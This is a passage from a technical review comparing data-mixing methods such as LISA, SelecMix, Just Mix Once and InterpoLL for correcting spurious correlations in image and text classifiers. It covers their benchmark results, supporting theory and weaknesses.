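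| CelebA | Gender | 0.31 | Both rules | 41.5 |
| FMoW | Year and region | 0.11 | Same class, any attribute | 3.2 |
| RxRx1 | Experimental batch | 0.007 | Same class, any attribute | 2.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.0004 | Same class, any attribute | 6.8 |

On FMoW, RxRx1 and Camelyon17, LISA did best when it ignored the attribute and blended any two samples of the same class. Yao and colleagues suggest that the correlation between class and attribute was too weak for restricting the pairs to help, so a wider choice of partners was more useful. RxRx1 has almost no such correlation by design, because every batch contains every class.

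These datasets also pose a different problem. In Camelyon17, for example, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from another. The hospital does not predict whether there is a tumour, but images from a new hospital look different. Accuracy was 70.3% for ordinary training and 77.1% for LISA, averaged over ten runs with standard deviations above six points. Blending only images of the same class from the same hospital gave 75.5%. The 1.6-point difference between this and LISA is well within the noise, so there is little evidence that blending across hospitals caused the improvement.

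Cramér's V is a poor guide to how much LISA will gain. Amazon's V is slightly higher than CelebA's, but LISA gained less than one point on Amazon and more than 41 on CelebA. CelebA's V is modest because it summarises the whole dataset, while the imbalance is concentrated in the blond class, where only 5.7% are men. Ordinary training fails on this small group, which has little influence on V, so the size of the rarest group within each class is worth checking separately.

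The statistic also doesn't measure how easily a network can detect the attribute. Yang and colleagues point out that a model cannot exploit a correlation with an attribute it has trouble detecting. A lake behind a bird is easy to see, but a reviewer's identity is much harder to infer from a few sentences.

Their benchmark gives almost the same values of V for Waterbirds and CelebA, but 0.19 instead of 0.87 for CivilComments. A comment can mention several identities or none, so V probably depends on how one assigns comments to groups. The rule of thumb is that cross-group mixing suits weak correlations and same-attribute mixing suits strong ones. LISA used only cross-group mixing on CivilComments, which fits the rule if V is 0.19 and contradicts it if V is 0.87.

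To test what happens with no correlation at all, Yao and colleagues balanced the groups in three datasets before training:

| Training on balanced groups | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7% | 88.1% | 86.1% |
| Random mixup | 74.3% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| LISA | 73.2% | 87.1% | 87.2% |

LISA scores within about a point of ordinary training everywhere, so using it when it isn't needed does little harm. Random mixup beats ordinary training by 2.8 points on CelebA, which suggests that blending also helps there in some way other than correcting the correlation.

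### Pixels, patches and hidden features

Blending is useful only if it changes the spurious attribute and keeps the sample recognisable as its class. Averaging pixels does this fairly well for backgrounds, since a mixture of lake and forest is somewhere between the two. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another, and the rectangle may contain only scenery and cover the bird. The resulting picture has no bird but is still labelled "waterbird", which teaches the network to use the scenery. Blending hidden features avoids such pictures.

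Yao and colleagues did not try all three techniques on the same dataset, so their results do not show which is best. Giannone and colleagues compared blending at different depths of a network on Waterbirds. They guessed which training images were in the minority instead of using group labels. They chose mixing ratios uniformly at random. The table gives the accuracy for each group.

| Where blending happens | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
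|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 98.4% | 84.2% | 77.7% | 93.0% |
| An early layer | 97.5% | 84.7% | 80.1% | 92.2% |
| The output | 97.3% | 85.9% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| A layer chosen at random | 93.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 90.8% |

Accuracy on waterbirds on land is 77.7% when mixing pixels, 84.7% when mixing at the output and 89.7% when mixing at a random layer. Pixel mixing may do worse partly because it did not rebalance the groups enough. When the researchers also repeated the minority samples, worst-group accuracy with pixels rose from 77.7% to 84.9%, and the worst group became waterbirds on water. When they also chose better mixing ratios, worst-group accuracy reached 87.6% with pixels and 89.6% with random layers, which is a small difference for a single dataset. The main experiments used a random layer on Waterbirds, an early layer on CelebA and the output on MultiNLI, so the best depth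 may vary by dataset.

Their group-interpolation theorem describes when blending features does what one wants. Suppose the features h of a sample are a product of two parts, one that depends only on the class y and one that depends only on the attribute c:

h = μ(y) f(c)

Both samples in a pair have the same class, so μ is the same for both. If f is linear, blending them in the ratio α gives

αμf(c) + (1 − α)μf(c̄) = μf(αc + (1 − α)c̄)

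The blend has the features of a sample from the same class with an intermediate attribute. A straight-line f is enough for this, even if the line doesn't pass through zero, because the two shares add up to 1.

The theorem follows almost directly from two demanding assumptions. The first treats all waterbirds as identical apart from their background, so a gull and a mallard would have the same μ. The second is hard to test with only two attribute values, because one can always draw a straight line between "land" and "water", whether or not the rest of the network treats the midpoint as a half-and-half background. The theorem also applies to blended features, not blended pixels. Early layers of a network are nonlinear, so the features of a blended picture can differ from the average of the two pictures' features. The better results at the output are consistent with this, although the experiment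 did not measure linearity.

In some tasks, samples have no suitable partners. Yao and colleagues mention data generation and object detection. In object detection, the label lists the objects in an image and their positions. Two street scenes almost never have the same cars and pedestrians in the same places, so they almost never have the same label.

### When mixup favours the shortcut

The finding of Chidambaram and Ge that random mixup can favour a nearly constant shortcut rests on a theorem about linear classifiers. They divide the features into a low-variance part L, such as a fixed background, and a high-variance part H, such as a bird that appears in many poses. Every classifier that minimises the mixup loss satisfies

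‖w_H‖ < O(‖Σ_L‖)

Here w_H contains the weights on the high-variance features, and Σ_L measures how much the low-variance feature varies within the classes. As the background becomes constant within each class, the weight on the bird goes to zero. This holds for every symmetric distribution of mixing ratios, except one that produces only unblended samples. The proof assumes that the low-variance feature differs between the classes on average and that the other features have some variance.

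The blended label causes this. If a blend is 70% waterbird, the loss is lowest when the output is 0.7. A feature that differs from one waterbird to the next pushes the output off this target, while a constant background keeps it there. With an unblended label, a higher score for the correct class is always better, so a feature that separates the classes by a wide margin is useful even if it varies. For ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, Chidambaram and Ge prove that if the bird's features separate the classes better than the background does, they account for at least half of the squared length of the weights.

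The theorem does not apply to cross-group mixing, which does not blend labels. Cross-group mixing also makes the background vary within each class, so the background would no longer be a low-variance feature.

LISA's other rule, same-attribute mixing, does blend labels. Both images in a pair have the same recorded background, so the background no longer differs between the classes and is not a danger. An unrecorded watermark that hardly varies within a class would still differ between the classes. If the argument about blended labels applies here, same-attribute mixing could increase the model's weight on such a watermark. This is an extrapolation, since the theorem assumes independently drawn pairs, but it is a reason to prefer cross-group mixing when the data may contain other shortcuts.

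### Mixing in a small labelled set

LISA needs the attribute of every training sample. Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*, need it only for a small set. Their method, Dispel, is for correcting a network that has already learned a shortcut. It combines a large dataset in which the shortcut predicts the class with a small one in which the groups are equally large. For each sample x in the large set, it draws a random sample x′ of the same class from the small set and replaces x with

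(1 − s)x + sx′

The label of x stays the same. The researchers tune the share s and then keep it fixed, whereas LISA draws a new mixing ratio for each batch. They can also blend only a fraction of the samples. The method mixes inputs when the whole network is retrained and features when only the last layer is retrained.

Dispel has no background label for x, so it cannot pair x with an image that has the opposite background. As a result, the correlation shrinks but does not disappear. If 95% of each class has its usual background, the difference between the class averages starts at 90% of the full difference between land and water. Blending in a balanced set reduces this to 0.9(1 − s), which is 54% at s = 0.4, while cross-group mixing would reduce it to zero.

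A larger s removes more of the shortcut but makes the classifier depend more on a few labelled samples, so it begins to fit their noise. Xue and colleagues analysed this trade-off in a linear model and checked it in simulations with 120,000 unbalanced samples, 128 balanced ones and 8,000 features. As s increased, the loss on the minority groups first fell and then rose. The best value of s was larger when the correlation in the unbalanced set was stronger.

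The saving in labels can be smaller than it looks. A balanced set of 128 images contains 32 from each of four groups. If waterbirds on land are as rare as in the Waterbirds dataset, annotators would have to check about 2,700 randomly chosen images to find 32 of them. The saving is much greater if the large dataset has millions of images, or if annotators can search for the rare combination directly.

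Dispel also has a version for attributes that occur in only one class. In ImageNet, flames appear mostly in pictures of cigarette lighters. The small set then consists of lighters with flames, and Dispel blends these into pictures of all the other classes without changing their labels. A purse blended with a burning lighter is still labeled a purse, so a flame no longer implies a lighter. This works around the missing-pairs problem without new images, but the lighter itself also appears in the blend under the wrong label. When Xue and colleagues removed the non-toxic comments about one demographic group from CivilComments, Dispel still had a worst-group accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 18.4% for the best alternative they tested.

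## Mixing when the groups must be guessed

When nobody has recorded the shortcut attribute, a method can guess which samples belong to the minority and still mix samples within a class. Just Mix Once (2022), SelecMix (2022) and InterpoLL (2025) do this.

| Method | How it finds the minority | Partner within the class | Average share of the presumed minority sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Mix Once | Mistakes of a partly trained network | Random sample from the other side of the split | Roughly half |
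| SelecMix | Similarity in a second network that exaggerates the shortcut | Least similar sample in the batch | 75% |
| InterpoLL | Mistakes of a small network | Random minority sample | 25% |

### Why early mistakes point to the minority

Networks learn easy patterns first. On Waterbirds the background is easy to detect and matches the class 95% of the time, so a network relies on it heavily early in training. It recognises a gull on a lake but misclassifies a mallard in a bamboo forest as a landbird. A mistake at this stage suggests that the background doesn't match the class. This signal fades later in training as the network memorises the exceptions. A network too small to memorise them makes similar mistakes even after full training.

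*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) gives this heuristic some theoretical support. It proves that in the first training steps of a two-layer network, a shortcut's contribution to the output grows linearly with the strength of the spurious correlation. If the majority group is much larger than the minority, predictions for majority samples move towards their labels considerably faster, so the outputs alone are enough to separate the two groups.

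The heuristic is less reliable when the network takes longer to learn the shortcut. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tested this with photographs of four kinds of scene, each usually containing one type of computer-generated object. Recreational scenes, for example, usually contain sports equipment. In the fast version, the equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it can be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball, so the shortcut takes longer to learn. The images are otherwise identical, and 98.5% of the images in each class contain the usual type of object. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

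| Method | Groups in training data | Fast shortcut | Slow shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Guessed | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | Guessed | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | Guessed | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Equal sampling of groups | Known | 64.4% | 69.9% |

SPARE clusters the network's outputs after the first one or two passes through the data. EIIL searches for a split of the data on which a trained model behaves as differently as possible. Guessing the groups worked as well as sampling equally from the true groups when the shortcut was fast, but even the best guess was four points behind when it was slow. Joshi and colleagues found that, with the slow shortcut, the guessing methods placed more minority samples in the majority group because the network was already using some genuine features early in training. None of these methods mixes samples, but Just Mix Once guesses groups in the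 same way as Just Train Twice and probably shares its weakness.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) also found that networks learn the shortcut first and retain it after learning the genuine feature. In one of its tests, repeating samples from the guessed minority did not improve worst-group accuracy. So even when networks learn a shortcut early, a method may not be able to make good use of the guessed groups.

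### Just Mix Once: blending across a guessed split

Just Mix Once trains a network normally for a limited time, then marks as minority every training sample the network misclassifies. This first stage takes 40 passes through the data at a low learning rate on Waterbirds, but only one pass on CelebA. The method then trains again on blends of one marked and one unmarked sample from the same class, keeping the class label.

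Giannone and colleagues first drew the mixing ratio uniformly between 0 and 1, but this did worse than Just Train Twice. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they therefore drew it uniformly in half of the passes and from Beta(2, 5) in the other half. They describe this as a slight emphasis on the minority. But in their formula the ratio is the minority sample's share, so the minority would supply only 29% of the blend on average in the Beta(2, 5) passes. Either the formula or the description has the two shares reversed.

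The next table gives worst-group accuracy for different amounts of group information. The means come from an earlier workshop version of the paper, in which Giannone and colleagues averaged five runs.

| Groups used by Just Mix Once | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed, mean of five runs | 87.5% | 83.3% | 72.5% |
| Guessed, best of five runs | 88.5% | 84.4% | – |
| True majority/minority split | 86.1% | 85.6% | – |
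| True groups, uniform mixing ratio | 90.5% | 86.1% | 81.5% |
| True groups, with GroupDRO weighting | 91.3% | 90.0% | 79.3% |

On Waterbirds, the guessed split scores 88.5% and the true split 86.1%. The mixing ratio is a more likely explanation for this gap than the guess. Each class has only two backgrounds, so the true split and the true groups contain the same information, yet uniform ratios raise the result from 86.1% to 90.5%. When both versions use uniform ratios, the true groups score 90.5% and the guessed groups 87.8%. On MultiNLI, knowing the groups adds nine points.

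The version with GroupDRO weighting mixes samples with others of the same class from the group with the highest loss in the current batch. It also gives more weight to groups with high loss. It does best on CelebA, but on MultiNLI it is about two points behind plain mixing with true groups.

The guess is poor. Waterbirds has 240 minority images, and after 40 passes the network misclassified only 115 of them, along with 153 majority images. The guess therefore finds 48% of the minority images (its recall), and 43% of the images it marks are minority images (its precision). If these rates are the same in both classes, only about 43% of the blends combine different backgrounds. Minority images make up about 23% of the images in the pairs, compared with 50% under a correct split and 5% in the original data.

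The timing of the guess matters, though it doesn't have to be exact. The next table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for guesses made at different times. In one column the researchers chose the final model by worst-group accuracy, which needs group labels on the validation data, and in the other by average accuracy, which does not.

| Passes before guessing | True minority images marked | Majority images marked | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average |
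|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | – | 64.2% | 39.7% |
| 20 | 107 | 290 | 84.4% | 72.7% |
| 40 | 115 | 153 | 87.5% | 81.8% |
| 60 | 110 | 128 | 87.0% | 82.7% |
| 100 | – | – | 81.3% | 69.0% |

The network probably still makes many mistakes unrelated to the background after 10 passes, and by 100 it has had time to memorise many of the exceptions. Between 30 and 70 passes, worst-group accuracy stays between 85.8% and 87.5% if the model is chosen using group labels.

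To test whether the split is necessary, Giannone and colleagues compared Just Mix Once with random mixup and with random mixing within a class. On Waterbirds the three methods had similar average accuracy, but Just Mix Once had much higher worst-group accuracy. The results appear only in a bar chart, so the exact difference is unclear. The comparison used the true minority labels, so it supports mixing across groups but does not test how well the method works when the groups must be guessed.

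Random same-class mixing is a weak baseline on this dataset. Only about 9.5% of its pairs combine different backgrounds, and minority images remain at 5% of the data. Its poor result could therefore come from the lack of rebalancing alone.

Just Train Twice is a better comparison because it repeats the marked samples instead of blending them. It reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 72.6% on MultiNLI, against means of 87.5% and 72.5% for Just Mix Once. On CelebA, Giannone and colleagues reported 81.1% for Just Train Twice in the workshop version and 82.8% later, against 83.3% for Just Mix Once. Blending therefore has at most a small advantage over repetition.

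With the true split, Just Train Twice fell to 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, far below Just Mix Once. Giannone and colleagues attribute this to repeating the minority samples too many times. The result shows that Just Mix Once is easier to tune, since it has no repetition factor to set, but not that mixing beats well-tuned rebalancing, which reached 88.0% on Waterbirds in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

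### SelecMix: choosing the least similar partner

*SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network alongside the classifier to measure how similar two images are in their shortcut attribute, instead of dividing the data into a majority and a minority.

The second network uses contrastive learning. It turns each image i into a vector zᵢ of length 1, and training brings vectors of the same class closer together while pushing other vectors away. The similarity of images i and k, relative to the rest of the batch, is

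pᵢₖ = exp(zᵢᵀzₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢᵀzⱼ/τ)

The sum covers all images j in the batch except i, and τ is a constant, here 0.2. Early in training, the easiest way to bring images of a class together is to use the attribute most of them share. Red zeros cluster with other red zeros, and a blue zero stays apart. Ordinary contrastive training would eventually bring the blue zero in as well. To prevent this, Hwang and colleagues weight each same-class pair by its current similarity:

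L = −Σᵢ (1/|Pᵢ|) Σₖ (pᵢₖ)^q log pᵢₖ

Pᵢ contains the other images of the same class in the batch, q is 0.7, and training treats the weight (pᵢₖ)^q as a constant. Pairs that are already similar get more weight than dissimilar ones, so training does little to make the network learn what a red zero and a blue zero have in common.

A training step then works as follows:

1. For each batch, choose at random between same-class and different-class pairs.
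2. In a same-class step, pair each image with the least similar image of its class. In a different-class step, pair it with the most similar image of another class.
3. Draw λ uniformly between 0 and 1 and give the original image the smaller of λ and 1 − λ. The partner gets the rest, 75% on average.
4. Label the blend with the partner's class, even if the two classes differ.

Most images belong to the majority, so the least similar image of the same class is likely to be from the minority if the batch contains one. But in a batch of 256 images with ten classes and 1% minority samples, only about 22% of images have a minority image of their class to pair with, compared with 72% when minority samples make up 5%. Even at 1%, though, minority images could serve as partners about 22 times as often as they appear in the data.

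Hwang and colleagues ran tests on three image datasets. Their Colored MNIST has ten digits, each with a usual colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each kind of object usually has one type of image damage, such as blur. BFFHQ contains faces, with age as the class and gender as the shortcut. The accuracies below are averaged over test data without the correlation, except for BFFHQ, whose test set contains only minority combinations. LfF (Learning from Failure) also guesses the minority with a second network but gives those samples more weight instead of blending them.

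| Dataset | Minority share | Ordinary training | Random mixup | LfF | SelecMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.7% | 36.9% | 63.9% | 70.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 50.5% | 46.2% | 78.6% | 83.6% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 65.4% | 59.4% | 85.0% | 87.0% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.1% | 76.3% | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.3% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 38.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% | 41.9% |
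| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 31.0% | 31.9% | 40.7% | 47.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 42.0% | 43.4% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.2% | 52.8% | 65.6% | 71.6% |

SelecMix beats LfF throughout, and by the most when the minority is very small. With a 0.5% minority, it leads by 6.6 points on Colored MNIST and 8.8 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with two or three points at 5%. This fits the idea that blending helps most when there are too few minority samples to repeat or reweight. But the two methods use different second networks, so part of the lead could come from guessing the groups more accurately.

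Both kinds of pair contribute, but which helps more depends on the dataset. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% minority samples, same-class pairs alone reached 41.4%, different-class pairs alone 37.7% and the combination 41.9%. On Colored MNIST, also with 1% minority samples, same-class pairs reached 74.6%, different-class pairs 81.9% and the combination 83.6%. Different-class pairs also did better on BFFHQ, with 70.3% against 66.2% for same-class pairs.

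Hwang and colleagues also gave SelecMix and LISA the true attributes. Neither method mixes the labels for same-class pairs, so they then differ mainly in that SelecMix gives the minority image the larger share of the mix. The table includes SelecMix with guessed attributes for comparison.

| Same-class pairs only | LISA, true attributes | SelecMix, true attributes | SelecMix, guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
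| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 49.0% | 58.1% | 58.5% |
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 67.1% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 87.0% | 90.1% | 89.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 37.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 38.6% | 40.6% | 41.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 53.4% | 53.9% | 54.4% |
| BFFHQ, 0.5% | 63.2% | 67.7% | 66.2% |

Giving the minority image the larger share helps in every row, and it helps more when the minority is rarer. The uneven share may also be relevant to LISA's failure on Colored MNIST with 99% correlation, where an even blend often hides much of the rare digit. In these tests, guessing the attribute works almost as well as knowing it.

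However, these datasets suit the heuristic. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets are partly artificial and satisfy the early-learning assumption by construction. They warn that SelecMix could increase a model's reliance on the shortcut when the assumption fails, and that it is unclear how to recognise such cases in advance. On BFFHQ, a classifier attached to the second network predicted gender with 59.1% accuracy, not far above chance. SelecMix still raised accuracy on BFFHQ by 15 points, so something other than correct guesses about gender may have contributed.

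The gains were smaller on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. Hwang and colleagues selected images so that age, gender or race correlated with the class, and mixed only same-class pairs. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 77.0% when the task was gender and the shortcut was age. The gain was below one point in the other three combinations of task and shortcut. LfF did worse than ordinary training in all four.

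### InterpoLL: adding a little of the minority to the majority

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) applies the idea to text. Word overlap is a common shortcut in MultiNLI, because when two sentences share most of their words, the second usually follows from the first. Overlap is misleading for a pair such as "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse". The HANS test set is made of pairs like this, with high overlap that doesn't predict the answer.

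InterpoLL trains TinyBERT, a small language model, and marks the examples it misclassifies as minority. The main model, BERT-base in most experiments, converts each example into a vector. The method then adds part of a random minority example from the same class to each majority example:

z = (1 − λ)h(majority) + λh(minority)

Here h is the vector from the model's last layer, and λ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5. The method leaves minority examples unmixed, whereas LISA mixes nearly all examples.

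InterpoLL therefore rebalances the data less than LISA does. If 5% of a class belongs to the minority group and the groups are guessed correctly, minority examples supply about 29% of the training material, compared with 50% in cross-group mixing. The spurious correlation shrinks by only about half.

The table compares InterpoLL with other methods on three tasks. The CivilComments figures are minority-group accuracy, and the Amazon figures are accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Each figure is the mean of five runs.

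| Method | MultiNLI | HANS | CivilComments | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 62.4% | 63.5% | 53.8% |
| Random mixup | 84.7% | 69.3% | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1% | 71.8% | 69.9% | 52.9% |
| GroupDRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | 69.5% | 53.3% |
| LISA | 84.5% | 72.2% | 70.7% | 53.9% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 73.9% | 55.2% |

InterpoLL scores 3.4 points higher than LISA on HANS and 3.2 points higher on CivilComments, with standard deviations below one point, and loses almost no accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples. It also beats Just Train Twice by about four points on both datasets, so blending seems to help beyond repetition here. Repeating InterpoLL's own marked examples without blending them would have isolated this effect better.

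Korakakis and colleagues found similar gains on two other language tasks. On test sets where the usual shortcut fails, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 68.7% for fact-checking and from 33.8% to 56.9% for recognising duplicate questions. GroupDRO reached 64.1% and 52.9%.

They also tried four distributions for λ on MultiNLI. Uniform ratios between 0 and 0.5 did best, while uniform ratios between 0 and 1, Beta(2, 2) and Beta(0.5, 0.5) all lowered accuracy sharply. Two further variants also did worse on HANS:

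- Blending majority examples into minority ones, the opposite direction, improved accuracy on majority examples but reduced it on minority examples.
- Blending majority examples with minority examples of a different class did worse than staying within the class.

In experiments, SelecMix worked best when the minority sample made up a large share of the blend, and InterpoLL worked best when it made up a small share. This may be because InterpoLL also trains on intact minority examples, so the blends don't need to contain much of them. SelecMix trains only on blends, so minority images would never appear clearly in training if their share were small. SelecMix also averages pixels while InterpoLL averages vectors, which may affect the best ratio too.

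The gains held for eight larger models, from about 340 million to 3 billion parameters:

| Model | HANS, ordinary training | HANS, InterpoLL | Average gain over five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 73.8% | 78.2% | 6.0 points |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.7% | 80.1% | 6.5 points |
| XLNet-large | 75.3% | 81.6% | 6.7 points |
| ELECTRA-large | 76.2% | 81.8% | 5.9 points |
| T5-large | 77.8% | 82.9% | 6.1 points |
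| T5-3B | 78.9% | 84.5% | 6.5 points |
| GPT2-medium | 61.2% | 67.8% | 5.4 points |
| GPT2-large | 70.8% | 77.4% | 5.7 points |

Within this range, the gain does not shrink as models get larger. But even the largest of these models is small and old compared with current language models, so the results are only weak evidence about those.

TinyBERT identified between 94.9% and 97.1% of the minority examples on four datasets, a far higher recall than the 48% for Just Mix Once on Waterbirds. But the paper does not give the precision, and a model that marked every example as minority would have a recall of 100%. The choice of guessing model makes little difference to InterpoLL. Five alternatives, including one where the main model found its own mistakes after two passes, scored between 74.8% and 75.3% on HANS.

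There is less evidence that InterpoLL removes the shortcut from the model's features. Korakakis and colleagues scored how easily word overlap could be recovered from the features, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. The score was 2.9 for ordinary training and 2.7 for InterpoLL, with standard deviations of 0.3. Just Train Twice raised it to 3.9. InterpoLL therefore avoids making the shortcut more prominent but may not reduce it.

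Korakakis and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on the early-learning heuristic, using an artificial shortcut. They gave each MultiNLI example a hint that was the correct class with probability p and a random class otherwise, but in the test data the hint was always random.

| Probability of a correct hint | Ordinary training | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80.1% | 80.3% |
| 0.4 | 75.2% | 75.1% |
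| 0.6 | 60.9% | 73.5% |
| 0.8 | 55.9% | 72.9% |

InterpoLL helps only when p is 0.6 or higher, where the shortcut is strong enough for the small model to follow it. As p rises from 0.2 to 0.4, ordinary training loses about five points, so the hint is already doing harm, but InterpoLL recovers none of that loss. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that InterpoLL remains effective for shortcuts that models are less likely to learn early.

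A second test removed two known shortcuts by deleting the training examples that fit them, such as pairs with high word overlap where the second sentence follows from the first. InterpoLL then scored 71.9% on HANS, compared with 54.3% for ordinary training. But if only the counterexamples remain, high overlap predicts that the second sentence does *not* follow. Removing the examples that fit then replaces an easy shortcut with its opposite, so this isn't a clear test of shortcuts that are hard to learn.

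### When some class labels are wrong

These methods are especially vulnerable to class-label errors because a mislabelled majority sample looks like a minority sample. If zeros are usually red and threes are usually blue, a network that relies on colour will predict that a red zero is a zero. If someone has labelled that image as a three, the prediction won't match the label, and the method will treat the image as a valuable exception to the colour pattern.

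Hwang and colleagues gave random labels to between 0.5% and 5% of the images in Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, where minority samples made up 1% of each dataset. At 5%, about 4.5% of the images have a wrong label, so mislabeled images outnumber minority samples by more than four to one. SelecMix still did better than the methods they compared it with, although the paper shows these results only as curves.

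This is surprising, since SelecMix would tend to select a mislabelled image as a partner, give it the larger share and keep its wrong label. Hwang and colleagues suggest that mixup's general robustness explains the result, but they did not test this. *SelectMix* (2025), which describes a different method with a similar name, suggests that the choice of partner matters. Its method chooses partners to counter class-label errors and reached 85.6% on an image benchmark with 80% random errors. Some other mixing methods lost more than 30 points at that error rate.

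Korakakis and colleagues introduced 5% synthetic label errors into their text datasets:

| Method | MultiNLI, clean | MultiNLI, 5% errors | HANS, 5% errors | CivilComments average, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 41.8% | 38.1% | 44.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1% | 36.9% | 33.4% | 38.9% |
| GroupDRO | 84.3% | 35.9% | 34.7% | 39.5% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 64.8% | 63.9% | 62.8% |

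InterpoLL scores 23 points higher than ordinary training on MultiNLI, but the scores for ordinary training are so low that they are hard to believe. It gets 41.8% on MultiNLI, where random guessing among three classes would get about 33%, and 44.3% on CivilComments, where random guessing between two classes would get 50%.

Other studies of similar models do not report such a large drop. In one test in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022), BERT lost only about 10% of its accuracy when 70% of the training labels were randomly made wrong. Errors that are less random do more harm. The same study found a drop of up to 35% on Hausa texts when simple automatic rules had produced the labels and 50% of them were wrong. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (Agro and Aldarmaki, 2023) also found significant losses when errors depended on the content of the text. But even in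 the Hausa test, accuracy fell less than in the InterpoLL test, with ten times as many errors.

MultiNLI is not unusually fragile in other respects. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021) removed whole classes of words, such as verbs or adjectives, from MultiNLI's training texts, and BERT lost 0.5 to 3.5 points. This is only indirect evidence, because it corrupts the inputs rather than the labels. Still, a fall of 43 points from 5% label errors suggests an unusual kind of error or a problem in training. InterpoLL's large lead in this test deserves little weight until someone reproduces it.

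### The group labels that remain

Methods that guess the groups in the training data usually still need group labels for validation. Worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels is the usual guide for choosing when to make the guess, when to stop training and which settings to use. Joshi and colleagues found that poor settings could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points, even within carefully chosen ranges.

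Just Mix Once explicitly relies on such a group-labeled set. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 88.5% with the set and about 83% without any group labels. The lower figure is still well above the 72.6% of ordinary training and the 62.5% that Just Train Twice reaches without group labels.

In the main SelecMix experiments, Hwang and colleagues follow earlier work and report the best accuracy each method reached on the test data, without using a validation set. This treats the methods alike, but it uses information nobody has in practice, so the published accuracies are probably too high. However, they kept the main settings of SelecMix the same across datasets and minority shares, which suggests it needs little tuning.

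InterpoLL appears to need the fewest labels. It has no repetition factor, and its small guessing model can train to the end, so there is no stopping point to choose. But Korakakis and colleagues do not explain how they chose its other settings. They compared the ranges for λ on HANS, the test they also used for their main result, and this comparison could have influenced their choice.

Researchers now treat group labels on the validation set as a separate level of supervision. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classifies Just Train Twice as "validation-group-supervised", and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* lists whether each method uses group labels in training, validation or both.

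The distinction matters in practice because a labelled validation set can also be used to retrain the model's last layer. On Waterbirds, the validation set contains 1,199 images, a quarter as many as the training set. Last-layer retraining on such a set reached 92.9%, compared with 88.5% for the best run of Just Mix Once, so it is worth trying first when these labels are available.

### Guessing groups in 2026

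InterpoLL seems to be the latest method that both guesses groups and mixes across them. Methods from 2026 use guessed groups in other ways. SAGE, for example, generates new images for the small clusters. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) runs GroupDRO with labels guessed by an earlier method, XRM.

Better group guesses would also help mixing, and two papers propose alternatives to guessing from early mistakes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) looks at how the model's confidence in the correct class changes during training. It proves, for a simplified model, that progress on majority samples always slows, while progress on minority samples either speeds up or slows less.

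Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, identifies minority samples after training has finished. By then the network classifies them correctly, but only because it has memorised them, and memorised predictions should be easier to change. Kumar therefore blurs each training image and marks it as minority if the prediction changes. This method doesn't require group labels or finding the right moment during training to identify the minority samples.

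On Waterbirds, this marked 70.4% of the minority images, with a precision of 36.6%. That recall is much higher than the 48% for Just Mix Once, though precision is slightly lower. Kumar used the guessed groups to rebalance the training data, which raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Rebalancing with the true groups gave 85.8%. The guessed groups could also be used to choose partners for mixing, but Kumar did not try this, and the evidence so far comes from a single run on one dataset.

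Other methods of guessing groups are much less accurate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, which clusters images by the regions that most influenced a network's decisions. For some minority groups, as few as 20% of the group labels were correct. The study suggests that the few minority samples may have been too varied to form a recognisable cluster.

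## What mistaken group labels do

Annotated group labels can be wrong too. An annotator may mistake a wooded pond for land or misjudge the gender of a face. Stromberg and colleagues cite evidence that up to 40% of human class labels in image datasets are wrong, and they expect attribute labels to be wrong about as often.

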